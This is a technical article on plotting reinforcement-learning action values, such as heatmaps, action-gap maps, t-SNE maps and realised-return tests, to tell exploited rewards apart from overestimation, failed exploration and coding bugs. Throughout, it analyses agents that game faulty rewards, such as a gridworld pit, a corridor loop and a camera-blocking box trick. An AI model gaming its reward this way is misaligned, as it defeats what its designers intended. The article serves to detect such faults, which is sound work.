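The pit experiment is small, covering one predictable map and two edits, with ten runs for each, in a paper mainly about a teaching tool. The developers deliberately left out random outcomes and neural networks, and they did not test whether people could diagnose the fault from the plots. The experiment shows that two opposite faults can produce the same behaviour, but not how often either occurs in practice. The exact values, which provide its decisive evidence, are also unavailable for most larger problems.

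Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposes a substitute that uses only the agent's own history, comparing its best training episode with what its learned policy usually achieves. A large gap means the agent found something good and failed to learn from it, while a small gap means the agent is limited by the experience it has collected. Across the environments and algorithms in the study, the best experience was two to three times better than the learned performance, so failure to learn from good experience was common.

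Comparing the agent's best episode with its learned policy would only partly help with the pits. Without discounting, a walk to the +5 pit scores 4.7 and a walk to the goal scores 9.3, so a single episode that reached the goal would show that a better outcome than the pit exists. But if every episode ended in a pit, the best episode and the learned policy would both score 4.7. For the +20 agent, both would score 19.7, so there would be no gap there either.

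Designers who can carry out the task themselves can also steer the agent to the goal and calculate the discounted return under the written reward. On the +5 grid this return is 6.38, compared with the agent's 4.00, so the written reward ranks the intended behaviour higher and the agent has failed to learn it. On the +20 grid the demonstration still returns 6.38 but the agent gets 16.86, so the fault is in the reward itself, which ranks the pit above the goal. The demonstration has to be reasonably efficient, because a roundabout route of fifteen moves to the goal would return only 3.85 and make the +5 reward look wrong when it was not.

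## Ways to plot action values, from small tables to deep networks

The agent in the pit experiment learns 100 action values, four for each of 25 cells, so one screen can show them all. A video game has far too many states for that, so researchers have to choose which ones to plot. They built most of the plots below for teaching or debugging, so we mostly have to use the arithmetic behind the values to infer how an exploited reward would look on them.

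### Plotting a whole table

The most complete plot splits each cell into four triangles, one per action, and colours each triangle by its action value. The teaching tool behind the pit experiment, described in *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), uses red for low values, grey for values near zero and green for high ones. On the original map, where a pit gives a reward of −10, triangles that face a pit turn red. With a pit reward of +5 or +20 they turn green, so a designer who expects red can see the problem without tracing any route. The pit's own cell stays blank because the agent never acts from it.

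The tool can also export a record of each step, including the difference between the target and the old estimate. In one of Jueng's exercises, students find the first large positive difference and explain where it occurred. On an edited map, this is often the step where the agent first fell into a pit. The tool's fast training mode skips the record, so students who use it may miss that step.

Triangles get hard to read on large grids. A more common plot colours each cell by its highest action value and draws an arrow for the action that has it. This makes peaks and routes easier to see but omits the values of all other actions. In cell 4 of the corridor, the map shows a value of 4.30 and an arrow towards the goal, but not the 3.84 for turning back to the loop. The arrow would flip if the goal's reward fell from 10 to 8.9, but a reader couldn't tell this from the map. Arrows also hide ties.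 When all four values in a cell are still zero, the arrow's direction depends only on how the program breaks ties.

An *action-gap map* fills in some of what is missing by colouring each cell by the difference between its best and second-best actions. These are the values for the left end of the corridor at γ = 0.9:

| Cell | Left | Right | Action gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.26 | 4.74 | 0.47 |
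| 1 | 5.26 | 4.26 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.74 | 3.84 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 4.26 | 3.87 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 3.84 | 4.30 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 3.87 | 4.78 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 4.30 | 5.31 | 1.01 |

On a larger map, the dip in cells 3 and 4, where the preferred destination changes, would appear as a dark line of small gaps between two brighter regions. There would be no such line if the agent preferred the exploit everywhere.

Small gaps have other causes too. The gap is small in cell 0 because moving left there bumps into the wall and wastes one move, whereas a step in the wrong direction usually wastes two. The gap is zero when two actions begin equally short routes to the same goal.

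The gap also depends on the discount factor. If no move earns anything on the way to a reward, a wrong step that the agent must retrace multiplies the value by γ², so the gap is (1 − γ²) times the state value. The gap is therefore 19% of the state value at γ = 0.9 and 2% at γ = 0.99. At the higher discount factor, the triangles in a cell look almost the same colour, and an error of a few per cent in the learned values can reverse the order of the actions.

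### Colour scales that change between plots

Plotting programs often fit the colour scale to each plot's values, so the same colour can stand for different values on different plots. If the brightest colour stands for the highest value on each plot, the +5 agent's route to the pit runs from 80% to 100% of full brightness, and the +20 agent's from 84% to 100%. Few readers would notice the fourfold difference in value. On a shared scale that ends at 20, the +5 agent's route has at most 25% of full brightness.

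Values beyond the end of a fixed colour scale all get the same colour. Groß, Klauck and colleagues had to choose where to end their scale in *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*. In Racetrack, a car on a grid must reach a goal without hitting a wall. At each step it can accelerate in one of eight directions or keep its velocity. Their tool draws a state's nine action values as a small round symbol, with a spike for each direction and a ring in the centre for no acceleration.

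The rewards lay between −100 and 100, but the networks' learned values ran from slightly above 100 to below −1,500. By default, the tool gives everything beyond ±100 the same colour as the limit, so a value of −1,500 looks no worse than −100. Users can instead choose the full range, and the tool then divides every value by the largest absolute value in the displayed policies. A value of 100 becomes less than 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the goal fades almost to the neutral colour. Limiting the colour scale could also conceal an exploit. If the scale for the +20 grid stopped at the goal's reward of 10, the agent's entire route to the pit would look as valuable as the last step to the goal.

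Sharing a scale does not help when the plots come from agents with different rewards, because doubling every reward doubles every value and leaves the best policy unchanged. *ReLVis* (Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about reward totals, which analysts cannot compare directly across runs with different reward functions.

### Slices through a larger state

A map of a grid has two dimensions, but the state in Racetrack also includes the car's velocity, so a map of the track can show the values for only one velocity at a time. One of the tracks has 233 free cells. With speeds from −5 to 5 along each axis, there are 121 velocities and therefore 28,193 states. A map for a stationary car covers less than 1% of them. If the car receives a faulty reward only at high speed, that map may not show it.

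Arrows on such a slice don't form a route either, because a car that accelerates leaves the slice. The loop check that worked in the corridor therefore fails. Groß and colleagues let the user click on a state and run the policy from there, and they can also draw the symbols for several velocities inside each cell.

Merging the slices by averaging can make an exploit hard to see. If a cell has a value of 50 at one velocity and 0 at the other 120, the average is 0.4. Taking the maximum keeps the 50, but the map then doesn't show which velocity produced it or whether the car can ever have that velocity in that cell.

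In a user study, Groß and colleagues asked 20 people who knew the field to find weak or dangerous regions of a policy, and 84% of their multiple-choice answers were correct. This is good evidence that people can read such plots, though the participants were looking for crashes and indecision rather than reward exploitation. In their case study, a policy from 70% of the way through training steered towards the goal in places where the final policy stood still. A map of arrows would have shown this abrupt change in behaviour, but only plotting the nine action values separately showed that a very small change in them had caused it.

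### When the table is too big

A deep Q-network version of Armstrong's box-moving task shows how quickly the number of states can grow. The grid has 35 squares, and each can be empty, hold a box or hold the robot, which gives 3³⁵, or about 5 × 10¹⁶, combinations. A table with four action values for each, at four bytes per value, would need 800,000 terabytes. Only about 59 million of these combinations are legal, since there is one robot and at most six boxes. A computer could store values for those, but plotting them at one pixel per board would fill 28 high-definition screens.

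Slicing also works badly here, because the obvious slice varies the robot's position and leaves the boxes where they start, but the exploit depends on first moving a box to block the camera. The programmers saw the agent push a box into the hole within about 3,000 actions. By 30,000 actions it seemed to be pushing a box into the bottom row first, as the exploit requires, but they found it hard to tell what the network had learned.

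A network still gives values for any board, so a researcher could compare pairs of boards that differ only in whether a box blocks the camera. If the network has learned the exploit, the board with the blocked camera should have the higher value. This works only for an exploit that someone has already thought of, so most methods for deep networks take their states from the agent's own play.

### Values along an episode

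The simplest of these methods is to run the agent, record the network's output at every step and plot it against time, with one line per action or a single line for the highest value. Two lines cross where the preferred action changes, and a rewarding loop shows up as a line that keeps cycling, as in the corridor. The plot covers only states the agent visits, so it misses an exploit the agent has not yet reached.

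Plotted action values can fall for harmless reasons. In Pong, where the first player to 21 points wins, a trained deep Q-network estimated lower values once it had 19 or 20 points, because it had few points left to win. The lines for different actions also lay close together while the ball was far from the paddle, because the next move hardly mattered.

The line alone doesn't show what in the image raised or lowered the value. Researchers studied this in an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player must reach a coin while avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava. The agent was an actor-critic, so its critic gave one state value per image, not one value per action. The only reward was a fixed bonus for the coin, and γ was 0.999, so the state value was roughly the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for time.

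The researchers traced this value to a middle layer of the network. They scaled the layer's activations from zero to their actual levels in ten steps and added up each activation's contribution to the change in value. Then they grouped activations that tended to contribute together. Some groups responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or enemies. The researchers coloured the matching parts of the screen to show which objects were raising the value and which were lowering it.

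To find mistakes, they searched for moments when events turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. At one point the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another it dropped from 94% to 85% for one step. A real buzzsaw was on screen, but most of the drop came from the network mistaking the crouching agent for a second one. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

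To test their interpretation, the researchers removed the buzzsaw signal from one copy of the network and the signal for left-moving enemies from another, then ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each version lost to each hazard.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
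| Without the buzzsaw signal | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the left-moving enemy signal | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit mainly increased deaths from the hazard it targeted. Deaths from right-moving enemies also rose in the third version, possibly because enemies can turn around. The edits did not fully blind the agent. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original agent lost 32.2% of levels to them, so the network must have had other ways to detect a buzzsaw.

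The edited layer feeds both the critic and the actor. The test therefore confirms that the layer detects these objects and that the agent's behaviour depends on them, but it does not show that the agent acts on the critic's value. An agent with a deep Q-network uses the action values to choose its move, so a similar test there would give more direct evidence about those values.

The researchers reported no exploited reward. If there had been one, this method might have shown that an object of no interest to the designers repeatedly raised the value. The agent would probably need to be trained on varied levels for this to work. Two researchers judged 70% to 96% of the groups interpretable for agents trained on 100,000 levels, compared with 4% to 53% for agents trained on only 100. With 100 levels, the value also rose smoothly through each episode, apparently because the network had memorised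 how long each level took.

### Maps of similar states

A plot along an episode keeps states in the order they occurred, but a plot can also place states near each other when the network processes them similarly. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) trained deep Q-networks on three Atari games and recorded 120,000 states from each, with the activations of the last hidden layer. They used t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a plane so that similar ones tend to end up together, and coloured each point by its value.

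In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The network had learned to dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball could bounce above the wall, and the values rose as the tunnel neared completion. One cluster of states came from a bug in the game emulator, which sometimes let the ball through before the tunnel was fully open. The network gave these states high values, as it did the states in the other tunnel clusters.

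Of the experiments described here, this one came closest to finding an exploited reward in a plot of values. It falls short because Zahavy and colleagues do not report that the agent tried to trigger the bug, and the ball still earned its points by hitting bricks. Colour would not have revealed the bug, since the legitimate tunnel states were equally bright, so the researchers had to look at the game images behind the plotted points.

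Their map of Seaquest, a submarine game, showed the opposite failure. The player earns a large bonus for surfacing with six rescued divers, but states with a diver on board had no higher values than states without one. The agent never carried more than two divers, so it had never received the bonus. Like the +5 agent in the pit experiment, it kept to the first source of reward it found.

The axes of a t-SNE map have no units, and two neighbouring points may be many moves apart. Explaining a bright cluster requires other information. Zahavy and colleagues extracted features by hand for each game, such as the oxygen level and the number of missing bricks. An exploit would probably appear as a bright cluster that none of these features explains.

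### Images made to have extreme values

All of these plots depend on someone looking at the right state. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead choose a value first and search for an image that produces it. They train a second network on 10,000 frames of the agent's play to compress each image into a 100-dimensional code and reconstruct it. A search then adjusts the code until the reconstructed image meets a target, such as high values for every action, a low value even for the best action, or a wide difference between the best and the worst. Searching over raw pixels instead gave meaningless patterns to which the agent assigned high values.

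In Seaquest, a search for images with a high value for each action in turn produced many that showed a submarine almost out of oxygen. These images appeared for every action, although only moving up makes sense in that situation. Test runs then showed that the agent died mainly of suffocation.

The researchers also trained actor-critic agents to drive in a simulator. Images generated for the brake action included an empty road, which exposed needless braking. Another agent trained only among pedestrians who crossed carefully. Images with a low expected return for this agent showed cars and traffic lights but never a person about to be hit. When the researchers moved the agent to a simulation with distracted pedestrians, it ran them over.

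These are all real faults, but none is an exploited reward. A search for high values could still help find one, because it might produce an image of an exploit that the agent rarely reaches in play. But the search will just as readily find states that the network overvalues by mistake. Its images can also lose important details. When the agent played from reconstructed frames, its score stayed at 14 in Pong but fell from 64 to 31 in Q*bert.

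### Interactive tools

Several tools combine plots like these with recordings of the agent's behaviour. *DQNViz*, by Wang, Gou and colleagues, lets the user search thousands of moves for patterns of actions or rewards. In Breakout, the researchers found agents that hesitated or kept repeating the same moves. The repetition held back training, so it is a different problem from the corridor's rewarding loop. They then wrote an algorithm that makes a random move when it detects such a pattern. Averaged over ten runs of 25,000 steps, an agent using the algorithm scored 4,899 with 503 random moves, while an agent that moved at random 5% of the time scored 4,199 with 1,269 random moves.

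*Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) introduces Vizarel, a tool that arranges the agent's stored experiences on a plane and enlarges the points where the target and the old estimate differ most. In a simulated running task, the pattern of these differences suggested that the critic was overestimating. The tool can also plot each component of the reward over time. Deshpande and colleagues propose that this could help designers prevent reward hacking, though they did not test this idea.

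Enlarging the points with big differences could draw attention to an exploit while the agent is first learning it. But the differences shrink to zero once the values settle, so a well-learned exploit would be among the smallest points on the plot. For the step into the corridor's loop, for example, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4.74, which equals the estimate of 5.26.

Kalra, Singh and Jose (2024), in *RLInspect*, reduce the action values to a single curve over the course of training. Their tool converts the values in a state into probabilities, with higher values getting higher probabilities, and measures how concentrated these are:

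$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad \text{confidence}(s) = 1 + \sum_a p(a)\,\log_{|A|} p(a)$$

Here |A| is the number of actions. Confidence is 0 when all actions have the same value and approaches 1 when one action's value is far higher than the rest. The tool averages confidence over a fixed set of states. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, confidence began to drop at about episode 650, around the time training broke down and the network's gradients almost vanished.

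Kalra and colleagues argue that confidence approaches 1 whenever training goes well, but the corridor is a counterexample. With exact values, the confidence in cell 1 is only 0.16. Multiplying every reward by 10 raises it to 0.999 and leaves the best policy unchanged. High confidence may therefore reflect only the units of the reward. It also can't show whether the reward is right, since an agent can be just as confident in an exploit.

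ReLVis was built with reward hacking in mind, but it plots behaviour against reward and does not plot action values. Saldanha and colleagues used it to compare two rewards for mountain car, one for reaching the goal and one for the car's height. Agents rewarded for reaching the goal learned to back up the opposite hill to gain speed, while those rewarded for height mostly pushed straight towards the goal. The researchers describe climbing at once as a short-term temptation but do not call it reward hacking.

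*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes PolicyExplainer, which shows an overview of state values and the action values of any state the user selects. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, which retrieves video clips of the agent's behaviour that match a user's query and worked better than fixed summaries in debugging tasks. A user who suspected a loop from a value plot could use such a tool to look for it in the agent's behaviour. *UNIPO* (2026) explains methods for fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning, down to the calculation for each token. These methods adjust the policy directly and need not learn action values.

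### Clipped rewards

Atari plots have a further limitation. Deep Q-networks for these games usually clip each reward to between −1 and 1 before learning from it, so the agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from one of 1,000. Google DeepMind's 2015 agent clipped rewards because scores differ enormously between games, and clipping let the same training settings work for all of them.

When rewards are clipped to a maximum of 1, a plot of action values shows how often and how soon rewards arrive, but not how large they are. Suppose a bug in a game pays out every 20 steps. At γ = 0.99, the value just before a payout is 1/(1 − 0.99²⁰), or about 5.5, whether the bug pays 10 points or 10,000. Seeing the size of the payout requires recording the unclipped score and plotting it beside the values.

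Clipping can also change which behaviour is best. In the pit experiment, it would reduce the rewards for the goal and both versions of the pit to 1, so the +5 and +20 grids would have identical optimal values. From the start, going to the nearer pit would be worth 0.57, compared with 0.10 for going to the goal. The original reward on the +5 grid favours the goal, so clipping alone would make the pit the best destination there.

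Reward clipping may explain one of Zahavy and colleagues' findings. In their version of Pacman, a brick is worth 1 point and an occasional bonus box is worth 100, yet the network gave low values to states with the box on screen. They concluded that it had not yet learned the right values. If their agent clipped its rewards as the 2015 design did, the box would have earned it no more reward than a brick, and the low values could have been correct.

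## High values that come from estimation error

A bright patch on a value plot shows a prediction, which can be wrong. An agent can give a high value to an action even if no reward, intended or mistaken, ever follows it. In CoinRun, one such error lasted a single step, when the network mistook a background shape for a coin. Other errors persist for much of training, and the agent acts on them as it would on a real reward.

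### The bias from taking a maximum

Suppose four actions in a state are all truly worth 5, and the agent's estimates are 5.4, 4.8, 5.1 and 4.7. The estimates are right on average, but the Q-learning target uses only the highest one, 5.4, so the low estimates can't offset it. Any action that leads to this state therefore gets a target that is too high.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of this *maximisation bias*. If m actions have the same true value, and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high on average by

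$$\varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

The formula holds because the m errors divide a range of width 2ε into m + 1 gaps of equal average width, and the largest error lies one gap below the top. The bias is 0.33ε for two actions, 0.6ε for four and 0.89ε for the 18 joystick actions of an Atari game.

The bias is largest when all actions have the same true value. If the best action is better than the rest by more than 2ε, the errors can't change which action has the highest estimate, and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large bias in fine-grained navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and a small one in board games with few good moves. On an action-gap map, the bias is most likely in the dark areas, where the gap is small.

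Random rewards can produce such errors even when the values are stored in a table. Suppose a room has ten levers, each of which pays a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. After one pull of each lever, the highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54, so the room looks valuable even though its true value is zero. After 100 pulls of each, the highest estimate averages 0.15. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on Q-learning's bias in a task much like this one, and the bound rises with the number of actions and the variance of the rewards.

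### How bootstrapping compounds the bias

The inflated target becomes part of an estimate, and that estimate enters the target for the state before it. Suppose every state has four equally good actions with fresh errors of this kind at each update. If b is the bias already present in the next state's values, the maximum there is too high by b + 0.6ε, and discounting multiplies this by γ. The bias stops growing when b = γ(b + 0.6ε), which gives

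$$b = \frac{\gamma \cdot 0.6\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

This is 11.4ε at γ = 0.95 and 59.4ε at γ = 0.99. Errors of at most half a point could therefore inflate values by nearly 6 points at the lower discount factor and nearly 30 at the higher one.

The end of an episode limits the build-up because nothing follows it to overestimate. At γ = 0.95, the value of a move eight steps from the end is inflated by at most 3.4ε on average. This inflation grows with distance from the end, while the value of a one-time reward shrinks with distance from the reward, so the inflation can flatten or even reverse the slope on a heatmap.

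Thrun and Schwartz used this conflict to estimate when learning would fail. On the best route to a single goal, the correct values rise with every step, and a large enough bias destroys that order. For a goal worth 1, five actions and a 60-step route, they expected failure under unfavourable conditions once ε exceeded 0.0094. They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal around an obstacle, and their best method failed completely at γ = 0.98. One of the less successful networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1.

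Comparing action values with the largest possible return can reveal some overestimates without further runs. If the agent can collect a reward of at most R only once, and no other reward is positive, a value above R must be wrong. If it can collect R at every step, the limit is R/(1 − γ), or 100 for clipped Atari rewards at γ = 0.99. However, many inflated values will be below these limits.

### Predicted values and realised returns on Atari

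Until 2015 it was unclear how much this mattered for deep networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) began by proving a more general result that holds whatever the source of the errors. If the errors in a state with m equally good actions average zero and their mean square is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With four actions and a mean square error of 3, it is too high by at least 1.

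They then measured the bias in deep Q-networks trained on 49 Atari games. At regular points in training, they ran the agent for 125,000 steps, recorded its highest action value in each state it visited, and averaged these values. After training, they ran the best policy for several episodes and averaged the discounted return it collected from each visited state. They plotted the average predicted value as a curve and the average return as a horizontal line, so that an unbiased agent's curve would end on the line. The predictions were too high in all 49 games, by amounts that varied widely.

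The overestimation was extreme in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where the researchers needed a logarithmic scale to show it. In both games, the agent's score fell when its value estimates began to rise sharply. In Pong, the agent played optimally despite a slight overestimate. An equal error in every value changes the colours on a heatmap but not the arrows, so the harm comes from errors that differ between actions and states.

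Their remedy, *Double DQN*, separates choosing an action from valuing it. A deep Q-network already keeps an older copy of itself, the *target network*, which it uses to compute targets. In the ordinary method, the copy both chooses the best next action and supplies its value. In Double DQN, the current network chooses and the copy supplies the value:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{copy}}\bigl(s', \arg\max_{a} Q_{\text{current}}(s',a)\bigr)$$

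Suppose the current network gives the four estimates from before, 5.4, 4.8, 5.1 and 4.7, and the copy gives 4.9, 5.2, 5.0 and 4.9. The ordinary target uses the copy's maximum, 5.2. Double DQN selects the first action, which has the current network's highest estimate, and uses the copy's value for it, 4.9. If the two networks made independent errors, the copy's value for the selected action would be correct on average in this case.

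Double DQN raised the score from 6,012 to 15,150 in Asterix and from 3,393 to 5,204 in Wizard of Wor. The median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. Since only the target had changed, this is good evidence that overestimation had been damaging the agents' play.

### Overestimation after Double DQN

The target network is a recent copy of the current one, so the two share many of their errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) reports that Double DQN still overestimated action values in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agents earned no reward.

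Nagarajan and colleagues' own method is closer to van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning*, the original 2010 version for tables. It trains two sets of action values on different samples of experience, and each set supplies the values for the other's targets. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and improved performance in 47. When they put the two sets in entirely separate networks, the values were often too low. That version's aggregate score was 23% above Double DQN's, compared with 31% for the version with shared layers, so less overestimation did not always mean better play.

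*Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) also found bias in both directions. In tests with many actions, Double Q-learning and a related ensemble method underestimated values, while the other methods compared overestimated them. The method in *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) discards the largest predictions when it forms a target, and its performance dropped substantially without this safeguard. Overestimation therefore remains a problem, and because the direction of bias depends on the algorithm, a reader of a value plot needs to know which algorithm produced it.

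A visitation map isn't enough to tell whether a high value comes from estimation error. Maximisation bias enters through the updates, so it can inflate the values even of states that the agent has visited many times.

### Actions missing from the data

An *offline* agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, so it can't try an action it has overrated and see the result, as an exploring agent can. Its network still outputs a value for every action, including ones that never occur in the data, and the maximum tends to select values that are too high. If a missing action is truly worth 2 but the network estimates 9, then at γ = 0.95 the step before it gets a target of at least 8.55. More training on the same data can't correct the estimate by showing what the action really earns.

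Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*. They trained offline agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with three sets of data:

- all the experience of another agent that had explored heavily for a million steps
- the experience of another agent as it came in, so that both agents learned from identical data
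- a million steps recorded from an expert

The offline agent did worse than the agent that had collected the data in every case, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The case with identical data is the most informative, because the agents used the same algorithm and differed mainly in which one chose the actions. With the expert's data, the offline agent soon learned to prefer actions that the expert had never taken. The problem also occurs outside continuous robot control. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), which tested offline agents on Atari games, the algorithms that performed best also had stable value estimates.

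The errors can be very large. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) measured them by subtracting each learned policy's true discounted return from its predicted value. The table gives the differences for three Hopper datasets. In the first two columns of results, the prediction is the lowest from a group of networks, a standard precaution against overestimation.

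| Dataset | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks | Conservative Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium (one policy) | 26 trillion | 885,000 | −7.48 |
| Medium-expert (several policies) | 3.71 million | 24,050 | −43.20 |
| Mixed (several policies) | 15 million | 2,470 | −10.93 |

Conservative Q-learning adds a training penalty that lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises those of actions in the data. Its value predictions were slightly too low, as intended. The penalty also makes the value gap between recorded and unrecorded actions larger than the true difference. An action-gap map of such an agent therefore partly reflects the penalty, and an exploit that is missing from the data may look much less attractive than it is.

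### Episodes that do not end in the code

A programming mistake can inflate values just as badly. When a move ends the episode, its target should be the reward alone, because nothing follows. Training code usually marks such moves with a flag. If the programmer forgets to check it, the target also includes the discounted value of a state from which the agent will never act.

The effect depends on that state's value. In a table that starts at zero, the goal's entries stay at zero and the mistake is harmless. A neural network may instead give the goal cell about the same value as the move into it. On the original map from the pit experiment, where the goal gives a reward of 10 and γ is 0.95, that value V would settle at V = 10 + 0.95V, which is 200. A reward of 10 at every step forever would have the same value, so on a heatmap the mistake looks like a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly.

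The mistake can also change the agent's behaviour. Many environments restart automatically, and the training code may wrongly record the start of the next episode as the state that follows the goal. The learned values then describe an endless series of episodes. On the +5 grid, going to the goal every eight moves would appear to be worth 6.38/(1 − 0.95⁸), or 18.96, and going to a pit every four moves 4.00/(1 − 0.95⁴), or 21.57. The agent would choose the pit although the goal is worth more under the written reward. Someone watching would probably suspect the reward, although the error is in the training code.

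The opposite mistake is to treat a time limit as a real ending. If the task would have continued, the target should include the value of the next state, and leaving it out makes the values too low.

### The realised-return test

All these errors make the agent predict reward that it does not collect. One can therefore run the policy and compare the predicted values with the realised return. An exploited reward passes this test, because the written reward really does pay out, while an inflated estimate fails it. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a careful version for Atari:

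1. Stop learning and let the agent play for 125,000 steps, with one move in 1,000 chosen at random. The few random moves prevent the agent from getting stuck, for example by never launching the ball in Breakout.
2. At every step of each completed episode, record the predicted value of the chosen action.
3. From the same step, add up the rewards that followed, using the discount factor and the clipped rewards from training.
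4. Average the predictions and the returns separately, then subtract the second average from the first.

Raw game scores are often much larger than clipped, discounted returns, so comparing a prediction with the raw score could make a badly inflated prediction look small.

In the pit experiment, the test would give these results from the starting cell:

| Agent | Predicted value | Realised return | Result |
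| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +20 grid, correct code | 16.86 | 16.86 | pass |
| +5 grid, episodes restart in the code | 21.57 | 4.00 | fail |
| +5 grid, correct code, failed exploration | 4.00 | 4.00 | pass |

All three agents walk into a pit, but only the first exploits a mistaken reward. A pass shows that the predicted reward exists, but an intended reward would also pass, as would a poor route that the agent values correctly. A fail doesn't rule out exploitation, because an agent can exploit a reward and also overestimate it. If the +20 agent predicted 30 and collected 16.86, the excess of 13.14 would be estimation error and the rest would still come from the pit.

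The average over all visited states can also hide a local error, since values that are too low in one region offset values that are too high in another. To examine one bright patch, it is better to start the agent there, force it to take the action in question, and then let it follow its policy. This requires a simulator that can start from any state, and several runs if outcomes are random. With an actor-critic agent, the actor has to choose the later actions, because the critic estimates returns under the actor's policy.

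The runs must also be long enough. The corridor's loop is worth 5.26 from cell 1, but an agent that circles for ten moves collects only 3.43, so a short run would make a real exploit look like an overestimate. After fifty moves the return is 5.24. At γ = 0.99, with rewards of at most 1, the agent needs about 690 moves before the rewards left out are sure to add less than 0.1 to the return. When a time limit cut an episode short, Nagarajan and colleagues added the discounted predicted value of the final state. This puts a little of the suspect estimate back into the test, but for over 98% of the steps in those episodes they had discounted it to less than 0.005.

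### Why a small Bellman error is not enough

Researchers often watch a cheaper number, the *Bellman error*, which is the difference between an action's learned value and its expected target. It needs no extra runs, and it is zero everywhere if the values are exact. A small Bellman error can nevertheless accompany a very large error in the values. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, write the relation between the two as

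$$\text{Bellman error}(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(s',a')\bigr]$$

where Δ is the learned value minus the true one. If neighbouring values are too high by similar amounts, the two terms nearly cancel. Suppose every value is 100 too high and γ is 0.99. The Bellman error is then 100 − 99 = 1. More generally, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 at this discount factor is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. Overestimation that has spread by bootstrapping affects neighbouring states in the same direction, so the Bellman error is particularly poor at revealing it.

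When a dataset is missing transitions, the Bellman error on it can be zero even if the learned values are badly wrong. For example, an environment might have two states and no rewards, with a dataset that contains only the move from the first state to the second. Both values should be zero. If the network gives the first state a value of 99 and the second a value of 100, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the target for the recorded move is 0.99 × 100 = 99. This matches the network's value for the first state, so the Bellman error is zero although that value is wrong by 99.

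Fujimoto and colleagues confirmed on simulated robots that a network can have a low Bellman error and still predict values poorly. They trained networks to predict the value of an expert policy from recorded data, using two methods. The first minimised the Bellman error directly, while the second repeatedly fitted the values to targets from an earlier copy of the network. On Humanoid, with the noisiest data, the first method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, compared with 483.69 for the second. However, its predictions were off by 63% of the average true value, compared with 10% for the second.

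If the Bellman error is zero for every state and action the policy can reach, the values are exact. Within a single algorithm, the error also tracked accuracy well when the data came from the policy under evaluation. But if the code bootstraps past the end of episodes, the computed error can be zero even when the values are 200, because the target contains the same mistake. Vizarel's enlarged points would not reveal this mistake, but the realised-return test would, provided it counts only the rewards up to the real end of each episode.

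### When overestimation leads to a real exploit

An agent that can still explore often corrects its own overestimates. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup point out that when an agent overestimates the value of an unfamiliar action, it is drawn to try that action, and the new experience then corrects the value. But the agent may also find a mistaken reward when it tries the action.

Suppose an agent in the corridor has learned to head for the goal from cell 3, where moving right is worth 3.87. An error in the network then raises the estimated value of moving left to 6, so the agent goes left. Without the faulty reward, that estimate would fall to 3.14, since the agent would have to turn round, and the agent would head for the goal again. With the faulty reward, the agent can discover the loop, and the estimate falls only to 4.26, which is still above 3.87, so the agent keeps going left.

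The patch on the left fades in both cases, so fading doesn't show that it was only an estimation error. The early estimate of 6 fails the test because even the best route to the left is worth only 4.26, but the later estimate passes. Repeating the test on saved versions of the agent would show the predicted value falling while the realised return under the written reward rises from 3.87 to 4.26.

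This sequence is an inference from how such agents learn, not an experimental finding, but it affects what designers should fix. Double DQN might have stopped the agent from ever going left, which would have hidden the faulty reward without removing it.

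## Splitting an action value by reward source, by time and by outcome

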